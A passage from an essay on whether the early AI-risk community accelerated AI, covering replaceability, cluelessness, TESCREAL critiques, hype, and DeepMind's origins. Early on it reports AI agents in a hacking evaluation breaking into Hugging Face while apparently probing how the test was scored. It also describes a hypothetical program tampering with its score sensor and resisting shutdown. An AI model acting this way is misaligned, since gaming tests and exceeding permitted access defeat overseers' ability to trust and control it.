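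Even that evidence has a problem, because Olah went on to co-found Anthropic. If the community helped to speed up AI, then some of the people who foresaw rapid progress were also helping to cause it, and defenders cannot take full credit for the foresight while treating the acceleration as negligible. Matthews also mentions that the Extropians, a circle of futurists in the 1990s, made many confident predictions that went badly wrong. Both Yudkowsky and Bostrom posted on their mailing list. Anyone who judges the community by its successes should also consider its earlier years.

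Correctly predicting AI's progress also doesn't show that early writers were right about its danger. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) found "exactly zero instances" by November 2025 of the runaway self-improvement that Good described and Bostrom analysed. That finding is less reassuring now, because the head of Google DeepMind said in November 2026 that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. This is still far from an AI improving itself without people.

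The community's simpler warning about misdirected goals has held up better. Karnofsky's example in 2016 was a program that tampers with the sensor reporting its score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Karnofsky's imaginary program went further by stopping people from switching it off, and the real attack was nowhere near a catastrophe. Still, the early writers described this kind of behaviour before any system could do it.

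The blogger henryaj, who had joined effective altruism in about 2013, answered Matthews that week, before outsiders knew whose agents were responsible. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* compares the community to virologists who correctly believe that viruses are dangerous and then make more dangerous ones in the laboratory. The post's examples are RLHF and the discovery of scaling laws, the regular way language models improve as developers make them larger. Without scaling laws, henryaj argues, no investor would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run.

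The post contrasts this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard kept the finding quiet and urged colleagues to do the same, and pressed the American government to build a bomb only when he feared that Germany was building one. henryaj argues that the people who scaled up language models saw no such rival, but concedes that others might have scaled them up anyway. The objection doesn't refute Matthews's main point, since he claims only that the community deserved a hearing, but it does show that the community could have been right without having helped.

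### Weak models as a warning

Bergal also doubts that slower AI progress would have been safer. She does not believe the community sped AI up enough for the lost time to have mattered much, and she expects that without the community people would be facing the same risks "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". Others add that because weak models arrived early, researchers could study them and the public could react to them.

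Speeding up AI can give people more time to learn from weak models before dangerous ones arrive, if it brings the weak models forward by more. Suppose that without the community, the first impressive chatbot would have appeared in 2026 and dangerous AI in 2031. If the community moved the chatbot to 2022 and dangerous AI only to 2029, people get seven years to learn from chatbots instead of five. But if it moved both dates forward by four years, they still get five years with chatbots and have four fewer years for other preparation.

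Defenders expect the first pattern because chips would have kept improving anyway, so AI would have advanced faster after a late start. The spending that followed ChatGPT points towards the second pattern. Investors are putting more than $650 billion into AI infrastructure in a single year to pay for stronger models, and their money makes those models arrive sooner too.

Some research does need a working model. Olah could not have studied the inside of a large language model before one existed. Other research mainly needs time. One reader of *What just happened?* argued that useful AI would have arrived eventually, and that getting it sooner deprived the field of "serial research time", the years of thinking in which each step can't start until the one before is finished. Hiring more people does little to replace those years. *Have we already lost* (2026), a pessimistic review of the field's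 prospects, likewise calls faster progress "definitely bad news" for any plan that needed more time.

Ngo disputed the claim about research in the same discussion. A commenter had told him that technical safety work had become surprisingly good in the past two or three years, and that events had vindicated those who expected AGI to come from scaling up existing methods. Ngo agreed about the prediction but thought the praise for safety work bizarre after the recent hacking incidents. The commenter then named several mathematical theories of learning and agency as work that seemed real, and Ngo pointed out that none of them required hands-on work with language models. The exchange suggests that the slower world would have kept some of the research that defenders value most, though other work, such as Olah's, plainly depended on the models.

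Weak models did persuade people whom arguments had not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was sceptical until he saw, during the pandemic, what language models could do. He then took a two-year position at OpenAI to work on safety. In *On being wrong about AI*, he describes the progress as "almost entirely empirical". His case supports the idea that early models work as a warning, but it also reduces the credit due to the early writers, because he changed his mind in response to the models rather than their arguments.

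Whether the warning did any good depends on how people responded to it. According to henryaj, by July 2026 the leaders of nearly every frontier company were calling for an agreement to slow or pause development. But henryaj thought the latest proposal, Hassabis's plan for an American regulator to which companies could choose to submit their models, was far too little and far too late. Another of Ngo's readers expected Anthropic to support a pause and counted this among the benefits of the company's existence. Ngo imagined Anthropic instead refusing to sacrifice much for a pause, because it thought itself so altruistic that falling behind would be bad for the world.

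## The view that the race would have come anyway

Some observers think rich companies would have competed to build powerful AI whether or not anyone at MIRI or Oxford had warned about it. They doubt that the early community changed the course of AI a great deal, which both its critics and its defenders assume. On this view, the community deserves little blame for the race and perhaps little credit for anything else.

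People who hold this view start with computing. Chips kept getting cheaper for decades, so methods that were impractical on the computers of 1990 worked on those of 2010. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers), won the best-known image recognition contest by a wide margin. Its three creators trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. In 2013 Google hired all three, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks. Both companies could use the technique almost immediately on photographs and advertising.

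None of this depended on fear of AI. LeCun never accepted the community's arguments. Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain in 2011 and later led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared concern about AGI to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Sceptics like them would have kept hiring and building even if Bostrom had never written about AI risk.

William Kiely made a version of this argument in a 2026 forum discussion about whether the safety community had in effect created OpenAI. He disagreed at first, but then remembered that Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* presented OpenAI's founding as good news, and concluded that Musk had acted with the approval of a significant part of the community. He still thought that a company like OpenAI would probably have appeared at some point, though Musk might have needed a different pitch. He reasoned that AI was always going to matter,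 and that in a market economy several firms were likely to compete over it. Their founders would also have given good reasons, such as stopping a monopoly, because people like to think well of themselves.

Kiely's point about motives weakens some of the critics' evidence. If every new AI company would have announced a noble purpose, OpenAI's announcement of one does not show that warnings about AI were the cause. His point about markets is weaker, because competition among technology companies was close to certain but a race to build AGI was not. When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, most of the researchers he met there thought the company's AGI mission was eccentric.

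People can also overlook a profitable technology for a long time. In a LessWrong discussion of how AI would have developed without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, one participant pointed out that solar power languished for a couple of decades, and asked whether Microsoft or Facebook would have concentrated on language models at all if they had led the field. The comparison with solar power is loose for neural networks in general, which were already earning money in the 2010s. It fits very large language models better, because few people then knew what they would be good for.

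### Was OpenAI's path inevitable?

The journalist Karen Hao rejects the view that the race was inevitable in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI. She argues that the company had a unique combination of billionaire backers, an unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Everything it did, she writes, was "the opposite of inevitable", and the race to build ever larger models "could only ever have arisen from the one place it actually did".

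Hao also shows how a belief that AGI was inevitable guided OpenAI. Amodei told her that since nobody knew what AGI would look like, the company looked for systems that weren't AGI but presented some of the same difficulties, hoping that handling them would prepare it for "the bigger leagues". As Hao points out, building a somewhat dangerous model is useful practice only if AGI is coming regardless. Otherwise, the company is bringing about the danger it says it is practising for.

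Ngo, who agrees with much of Hao's criticism, thinks she goes too far here. In *What just happened?* he replies that language models could have come from somewhere other than OpenAI, and that she does not take Moore's law seriously enough. Moore's law is the long-running tendency of chips to hold more transistors, which has made computing much cheaper. If a training run costs $10 million, only an unusually committed laboratory will risk it. But if the price of computing halves every two years, the same run costs $1.25 million six years later. At that price an ordinary corporate research team can try it out of curiosity, and sooner or later one would.

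This is a good answer to the claim that only OpenAI could have built large language models. But Hao was writing about the cost of the models and the race to enlarge them, and cheaper chips do not explain why companies chose to spend more each year when they could have spent the same and still made progress. OpenAI persuaded them that larger models were worth the money, though any company that made a popular chatbot might have done the same. In his biography of Hassabis, Sebastian Mallaby calls OpenAI's early scaling work "the starting gun" of the race. That description fits both sides of the argument, since it credits OpenAI with starting the race but implies that other companies were ready to join it.

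Hao has another reason to distrust talk of inevitability. In an interview with Drilled, a climate news outlet, she compared the AI companies' rhetoric with the oil industry's and rejected the idea that commercial AI is bound to continue on its current path. A company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if the public thinks nothing can be done. That is a good reason for caution when an AI company makes the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Ngo, who believes part of it, is among the companies' harshest critics.

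### Jumping down the slippery slope

Ngo thinks the belief in inevitability did a lot of harm even where it was partly true. He uses the phrase "jumping down the slippery slope" for the error of considering an outcome so inevitable that contributing to it hardly matters, and so becoming one of the main forces bringing it about. His central example is Altman's first email to Musk about starting what became OpenAI. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

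Altman may have been right that nobody could stop AI, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because an inevitable event can still come sooner or later, and in a better or worse form. A murderer can't excuse the killing by saying that the victim would have died eventually. Similarly, a person who helps to start a race is responsible for how much sooner AI arrives as a result, and for any care that the competitors give up, even if somebody else would eventually have started one.

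Ngo traces the mistake partly to a habit of thinking "on the margin", or asking what difference one more person makes to something many people are already doing. That works for a voter or a small investor. But in 2015 very few people took superintelligence seriously, so each of them could have a large effect. He compares such arguments to an investor's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. The investor has to guess what others will do while they are guessing too, and the investor's own money makes the bubble bigger.

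One commenter objected that Altman had made no mistake and had just seen a chance to gain power and taken it. Ngo himself suspects that Altman's instincts are largely about power. If so, the claim that the race was inevitable was a pretext, and a better argument would not have changed Altman's mind. The diagnosis of a mistake is a better fit for the safety researchers who later joined OpenAI, because many of them did want to prevent a race.

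Another reader asked how far people should go to avoid the error. The reader did not think safety researchers should join the many thousands of people who already dismiss superintelligence as hype, in the hope of bursting the AI bubble, or that they should refuse to use ChatGPT. Some contributions really are too small to matter, and a monthly subscription contributes far less to the race than founding a laboratory does. Most of the hard cases, such as taking a research job, fall between the two.

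### When everyone is replaceable

Every member of a group can use replaceability as an excuse at once. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe can each build a chatbot that will set off a race. If all three refuse, nobody else will be able to build one for three years. All three fear a race. Ana builds the chatbot anyway and says that Ben would have done it if she hadn't. Ben would have said the same about Chloe, and Chloe about Ana.

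Each of them is telling the truth. Without Ana, the chatbot arrives on the same day, so her counterfactual impact is zero. The same is true of Ben or Chloe if one of them builds it instead. Without any of the three, it arrives three years later. Their individual effects therefore add up to zero, even though together they leave the world with three fewer years before the chatbot arrives.

The excuse would also hold for the group if Dan, who has never worried about AI, were ready to build the same chatbot that month. Anyone who says the race was inevitable therefore has to show what outsiders would have done. Showing that someone else in the community would have done the same thing is not enough. Ngo made this complaint about ChatGPT.

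The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in 1975. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of ethics course notes from Pomona College, summarises his view. One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory because someone else would otherwise take it. Glover accepts that an act isn't wrong if it makes no difference at all, but he thinks people reach that conclusion too easily. In another case, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice any one bandit's theft, but the village goes hungry. Glover says each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm equal to one whole lunch. Thousands of engineers who each improve a model slightly are in a similar position.

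Glover also describes spirals, in which a small act changes what other people do next. For example, a party that loses a few votes looks like a loser and then loses more. A new AI laboratory can start a spiral of growing competition by alarming rivals and showing investors that such companies can raise money. Its founders may therefore have made a difference even if somebody would eventually have built the same model.

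80,000 Hours once put a lot of weight on replaceability, arguing that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 lives, because another surgeon would have done many of the operations. Todd (2015), in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, took back some of this advice, because employers often can't find a suitable substitute when somebody turns down a skilled job, and leave it empty. Few people could train large neural networks in 2015, so the correction probably applied more to AI laboratories than to hospitals. People who joined OpenAI in its first years on the grounds that somebody else would have taken the job could have read this correction.

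Ngo's remedy is for people to act as if they were choosing for a much wider group than themselves. He argues that others may copy them, and that underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it. Ana would have refused under this rule.

The rule shares a weakness that Glover saw in the question "what if everyone did it?", which is that the answer depends on how one describes the act. If everyone worried about AI joined an AI company, the race would probably speed up, but perhaps not if they all sincerely meant to slow the company down. Wei Dai, an early LessWrong contributor, also doubts that people's decisions are linked closely enough for one person's choice to stand for many. But he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for other reasons. He thought its plans increased the risk, and he didn't want to signal approval or acquire a financial reason to think well of the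 company.

### Whether the warnings were replaceable too

If the laboratories would have been founded without the early writers on AI risk, the safety movement might have been too. Wiener and Good had published the main worry by 1965. In the LessWrong discussion, a participant who thought the early writers had changed little listed other sources of the same ideas, including introductory philosophy courses and published forecasts of when computers would overtake people. The participant described Yudkowsky's introductions of founders to funders as a catalyst that sped things up slightly, and guessed that AI would be at most about a year behind without him and Bostrom. Applied consistently, this view implies that the early community had little effect on either the race or safety.

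Defenders of the early work reply that the companies were more replaceable than the warnings, because there was money to be made in AI. An imagined history posted on LessWrong illustrates this argument. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies develop language models slowly and sell them as dull office software. When the models cheat or cause deaths, managers add monitoring screens and carry on. Eventually someone notices that larger models work much better. By then hardware is cheap and plentiful, so progress becomes very fast in a world that has hardly discussed the danger.

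The author says that the story is not evidence, and its outcome depends on an assumption that money would lead people to rediscover scaling but nothing would lead them to rediscover the risk. Scott Aaronson's experience suggests otherwise, since the models themselves made him worry. People would presumably have come to worry this way in the slower world too, though later and with less research ready to use.

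Nobody can settle this by looking for people who discovered the danger independently because, as another participant noted, almost anyone capable of doing so had probably already absorbed Yudkowsky's ideas. The same problem applies to the labs, since no one can observe how Google would have developed AI without DeepMind or OpenAI.

### Sign uncertainty

The claim that the community changed little is different from the claim that nobody can tell whether it did good or harm. In the forest example, the charity changed little if the government would have built the same road and sent the same rangers a few weeks later. But if nobody knows whether the government would have waited three years or eight, nobody can tell whether the charity helped or harmed the forest. This is sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether the total effect is positive or negative.

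Jaan Tallinn financed both MIRI and AI companies. When a critic asked whether the safety work he paid for had made up for the AI development he also paid for, he agreed that it was a real question and added that "sign uncertainty sucks". He said the issue comes up repeatedly in grant debates at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes some of his money. He kept investing, partly because he thought the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere. He also said the worry sounds strange to other investors, and that he could not remember any founder outside AI asking whether a startup might do more harm than good.

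In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains when such ignorance matters by distinguishing simple cases from complex ones. Helping an old woman across a road delays the traffic by a few seconds, which may change who meets whom and which children are born for centuries afterwards. This is a simple case, because there is no reason to expect these unknown effects to be better if one helps than if one doesn't, so they cancel out and give no reason not to help. In a complex case, there are real reasons to expect good and real reasons to expect harm, and no clear way to weigh them. Warning ambitious people about AGI seems to be a complex case, because it could predictably produce both safety researchers and rivals.

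Suppose the warnings might do either good or harm, each of size V. If the chance of good is p, the expected effect is pV − (1 − p)V, or (2p − 1)V. In the simple case, p is one half and the expected effect is zero. In the complex case, a careful person may be able to say only that p is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the expected effect is between −0.2V and +0.2V. The middle of that range is also zero, but the evidence gives no reason to choose the middle over any other value in the range.

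Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, explains why the two cases differ. A cause is sensitive if it would have failed if small details had been different, and insensitive if it works under most conditions, as a light switch does. The old woman's crossing changes the future only through many accidents, for which nobody can be held responsible. Complex cases usually involve several insensitive causes that push the outcome in different directions.

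This distinction helps in judging the early community's responsibility. Thiel's meeting with DeepMind's founder at a particular event depended on small details. The tendency of some listeners to respond to a warning about AGI by trying to build it first did not depend on such details, and the critics of 2013 and 2015 showed that it was foreseeable. The community is therefore more responsible for this general response than for which companies exist.

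Friederich applies his argument to work of this kind, warning that drawing attention to a neglected danger can alert people who will misuse the information, and that trying to make AI safe by outcompeting careless developers could bring dangerous AI before anyone knows how to control it. Such effects are hard to check in advance. When critics wondered whether giving away malaria nets did hidden damage, the charity evaluator GiveWell could study past distributions for signs of resistant mosquitoes or ruined local sellers, but AI has developed only once, so there are no earlier cases to study.

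DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises a more radical argument that people understand the distant consequences of their actions too crudely to rank one option above another. If that is right, the early community had no good grounds for thinking its warnings would help, and its critics have none for thinking silence would have been better. *The Learning Trap*, an essay that tests the argument with simulated agents, describes the usual reply that people who act on their best guesses do better than people who refuse to choose. This reply is more persuasive when people see results soon enough to correct their guesses, but 26 years after Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, people still disagree about whether the early work did more good than harm.

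## The view that the harm was hype and concentrated power

Some of the early community's harshest critics do not expect AI to cause human extinction, or doubt that superintelligence is near. They measure the damage by the money and power a few AI companies now hold, the harm those companies' products already do, and the attention that talk of the end of the world takes from both, rather than by the years lost to hurrying AGI. These harms are easier to observe than a change in the odds of catastrophe.

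### Gebru and Torres on "TESCREAL"

Google fired the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, by her account over her concerns about language models, and she then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, spent years in the movement that studies extinction risk before turning against it. In 2024 Gebru and Torres published a paper in the journal First Monday about why so many people want to build AGI.

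They blame seven overlapping ideologies, which they call "TESCREAL" after the initials. Transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism all look forward to technology transforming humanity, whether by enhancing people, creating superintelligence or settling space. Rationalism is the community around LessWrong. The others are effective altruism and longtermism, which gives people in the far future great weight in ethics. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) attributes four features to the whole group: descent from twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, belief in both a coming paradise and a possible apocalypse, a habit of ranking people by intelligence along with other prejudices, and backing from billionaires such as Thiel, Musk, Tallinn and Moskovitz.

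The paper's most concrete criticism is that nobody can write a full list of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas a company that makes brakes knows what they are for and can check whether they work. Gebru and Torres therefore consider the pursuit of AGI unsafe whether or not it ever succeeds. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, they add that the movement centralises power while using the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

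On this view, many of the company safety researchers whom defenders count as a benefit belong among the harms.

Gebru and Torres had explained why these ideas appeal to the rich in a 2023 public discussion, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Torres cited an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the future. If so, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10^40 saves 10^18 lives on average, more than 700 million times the 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty. Gebru called this way of thinking "a secular religion that aligns very well with large corporations", because billionaires can follow it by trying to save the future, without giving up their money or treating their workers better.

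Ozy Brennan answered the critique in the magazine Asterisk with *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan finds the label useful for pointing out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, but misleading as the name of a single creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also argues that hardly anyone reorganises their life around a one-in-a-billion risk. People who fear AI mostly expect it soon and consider the danger substantial, and they don't need 10^58 future people to justify their concern. A 1 percent chance of killing the eight billion people alive today is already an expected loss of 80 million lives.

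Brennan therefore thinks the real disagreement is a factual one about whether AI might drive people extinct within a few decades. This seems right. Tracing these beliefs to eugenics may explain why some people find them attractive, but it can't show whether AI is dangerous. Gebru and Torres also accept that many people trying to build AGI don't hold these beliefs.

### The agreement with the internal critics

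Torres told the history to a wider audience in a 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Much of it matches Landau-Taylor's 2025 essay, including the claim that nobody has done more to speed up AGI than the people who fear it. Torres goes back further, to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001. The list's description included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", and Legg posted there.

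Like Ngo, Torres blames the belief that somebody would eventually build AGI, and adds that many who held it thought they were the cleverest and safest people to do it. Torres goes further than Ngo, finding it plausible that without the "doomers" there would probably be no AGI race at all. Torres supports this by citing connections between people, as Landau-Taylor does, but does not work out what Google or Facebook would have done on their own.

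The two kinds of critic disagree about what should happen next. Ngo thinks the danger is real and wants the community to hold its members to account. Torres calls the movements themselves the greatest underlying danger and wants governments to stop listening to them. The article compares the movements to people who drilled a hole in a boat and now ask to be made captain. Torres doesn't consider AI harmless, though, and according to Brennan supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent. Torres could therefore support the same ban as Yudkowsky, though they disagree about almost everything else.

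Gebru sees the same pattern in Musk's career. She says that whenever somebody else controls a leading AI company, he warns of an apocalypse and starts another company. He helped to found OpenAI after Google bought DeepMind, and in 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause and then announced xAI. Gebru remembered the announcement coming the next day, while Torres writes that it came four months later. Either timing fits the pattern, but the pattern is better evidence about Musk than about the people who warned him.

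### Alarm as advertising

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about the coverage of technology, made this charge against Altman in April 2023. Her Techdirt article *The AI Doomers' Playbook* says, "The paranoia is the marketing." She compared it with the alarm over disinformation on Facebook, which made Facebook seem able to persuade anyone of anything, and so more attractive to advertisers. She was harsher about the institutes that warn of AI for a living, because alarm is the only thing they sell.

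Academic critics have since extended the argument. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls fears of extinction "wishful worries", meaning imagined threats that hide current ones and help a few companies keep control. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) finds that even protest against the companies can add to the hype, by treating many different technologies as one powerful thing called AI. The argument gets weaker as it is extended, because if praise, fear and protest all help the companies, it is hard to see what anyone could say that would not.

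Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence that warnings had raised investment and found none. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the risks of their products. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but the argument about ChatGPT doesn't depend on trusting them.

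It holds up less well for the years before ChatGPT. DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015 had nothing to sell, so anyone who gave them money was backing an idea about what AGI would mean, and the early writers had done more than most to spread that idea. Their warnings could attract investors and still be sincere. Legg named AGI as his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, and Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, before either had a product to promote.

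### Marcus and the Pentagon

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, extended this argument to state power in March 2026, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in control. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI instead.

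Marcus thinks people who proclaimed that AGI was imminent helped cause this. They seemed independent of the companies and had influence in Washington, so their forecasts were free publicity, and the White House came to see language models as vital to the nation's survival. Governments then wanted the technology badly enough to take it. Marcus fears that armies will use unreliable systems in war, that "melodrama" will distract from cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography, and that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives.

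The blogger BB's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) builds on an essay by Casey Mock, who compared Hegseth to a six-year-old who has seen endless advertisements for a toy and is then driven past the restaurant that gives it away. Mock complains that the AI risk community planned for officials who respond sensibly to careful arguments and forgot about impulsive ones. He wrote that the propaganda had gone on for at least the last three years, which BB corrected to "much longer than that".

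Forecasts of AGI did reach the military. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* describes defence thinkers absorbing Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI would bring a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage". In February 2026 the US Marine Corps' university press published *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, in which Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human thinking within a decade. These sources show that the ideas were circulating, but not that the forecasts influenced Hegseth, and armies have always wanted better software. "Seize" is also too strong a word for what Marcus describes, since the Pentagon punished one supplier and hired another.

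Unlike Torres, Marcus takes the long-term danger seriously. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety and thinks even 10 or 20 years would not be long. He objects to exaggerated dates, though events have gone against him on this point.

### Progress the sceptics did not expect

Marcus appended to the March post a list, drafted in the summer of 2025, of reasons to dismiss forecasts of AGI within two or three years. He wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted on their own. He also wrote that talk of AGI risk would become relevant only when AI could outcompete human scientists and technologists, and that he saw no evidence of this outside menial work such as completing lines of code.

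METR reported in November 2026 that public models had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. On 2 December Anthropic posted a proof by one of its internal models that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. It has not yet been two or three years since the summer of 2025, so Marcus may still be right about AGI. He is also still right that the systems make mistakes. NPR reported in November that 14 percent of the answers seven chatbots gave in October about voting logistics were wrong or out of date.

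This progress weakens the charge of hype, because a warning that a technology will be powerful is not hype if it turns out to be right. It also weakens Marcus's account of the Pentagon, which had reason to want these systems even if nobody oversold them. But it strengthens the charge of concentrated power, because control of a few laboratories matters much more if their models can do the work of scientists than if they only complete lines of code.

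### Do the two concerns compete?

The claim that fear of extinction distracts people from present harms became common in 2023. In June of that year, the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Humanity in the Age of AI* later cited Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry, for a similar view. People on both sides argued over the claim for some time before anyone tested it.

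*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in content more than in tone. All participants then rated various risks.

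The extinction stories raised fear of catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the stories' effect on people's ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, compared with the control group.

| Question about immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
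| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious would they be? (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the distraction claim were true, the numbers should be negative. Only one is, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the first study's increase of 0.18 was clearly significant, although the fall of 0.42 came very close. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

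*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from the AI risk side, goes too far in taking the experiment as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiment measured what members of the public thought just after reading five short items. Critics such as Whittaker are mainly worried about distracting regulators, whose limited time makes it harder for them to draft laws on two problems at once than it is for voters to worry about both.

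The evidence about institutions is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. The Ford Foundation also kept funding Gebru's institute, giving it $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a few months after the extinction debate reached the front pages. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counts 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025: 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on both. It also finds that 83 percent of collaborations stay within one field. The nearly equal totals rule out the idea that safety research replaced ethics research, though one field may still have grown at the other's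 expense.

Experts don't divide neatly into the two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose the three kinds of harm that worried them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power, Gebru's main worry, with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. Dangerous capabilities, a favourite subject of AI safety researchers, received 21.6 percent.

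Before 2017 the early community can hardly have taken much money from work on present harms, because it had so little of its own. Even later, its warnings may not have held the public's attention for long. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that talk of extinction has not produced lasting mobilisation, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This is a problem for the critics, because a message that few people dwell on cannot distract them much, and also for defenders who count public concern among the early community's achievements.

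## Whether DeepMind needed the AI risk community's help

DeepMind is the oldest of the three companies that critics blame on the early AI risk community, and the help it got from that community is the easiest to trace. Its founders met their first investor through the Singularity Summit, MIRI's old conference. How much the meeting mattered depends on what Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg would have done without it.

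### The road to Thiel

Hassabis, a chess prodigy from north London, wanted to build thinking machines long before he dealt with the institute. Hal Hodson's 2019 article for the magazine 1843, *DeepMind and Google*, describes him telling a Japanese board-game master in 1997 that he would one day write a program to beat the best human Go player. He ran a video game studio until 2005 and then took a PhD in neuroscience at University College London to learn how the brain works. In *The Infinity Machine*, a biography that draws on more than 30 hours of conversation with him, Mallaby (2026) writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd".

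Legg was closer to the AI risk community. He had posted on Yudkowsky's mailing list, and on Halloween 2009 he spoke about machine superintelligence to 50 people at a transhumanist meeting in London. In *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, David Wood (2009) thought Legg's closing slide, a scenario for the early 2020s, deserved a lot of attention.

But Legg did not accept the institute's plan. In a blog post that August, later shared on LessWrong as *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he had written that he thought the institute wanted one centrally coordinated project to design a provably correct system, and that relying on a single, heavily constrained approach would almost certainly fail. He proposed "a kind of AGI VC company" that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. Researchers would work on general ideas about safety in the background. Once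 a team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

Legg and Hassabis met at University College London and founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis from his schooldays. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Summit in San Francisco about how neuroscience could guide efforts to build AGI. His opening slide showed the DeepMind logo in public for the first time.

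Accounts differ on how Hassabis came to meet Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and the lecture was an excuse to get one minute with Thiel. Hassabis told the New York Times, as Business Insider reported, that he had prepared for the meeting for a year and had chosen to talk about chess because he knew Thiel loved it. He talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, and Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day. Millicosm's *Book Review*, which summarises Mallaby's version, gives the AI risk community a larger part. In that version, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, an excerpt from Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, also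 credits Yudkowsky with easing the connection, but Hodson does not mention him.

These versions can all be true. If Hassabis really had planned for a year, Yudkowsky made it easier for him to meet Thiel, but a speaker with a good line about chess could probably have got a minute with Thiel some other way. The conference would have been harder to replace, because it gave Hassabis, who was then unknown, a reason to be near Thiel, who already wanted to hear about AGI.

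Thiel wanted to hear about it for reasons other than its possible danger. At the 2009 Summit he had said that his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the economy needed new technology. So the community's contacts helped DeepMind get its first money, but the community's warnings were not what persuaded Thiel to invest.

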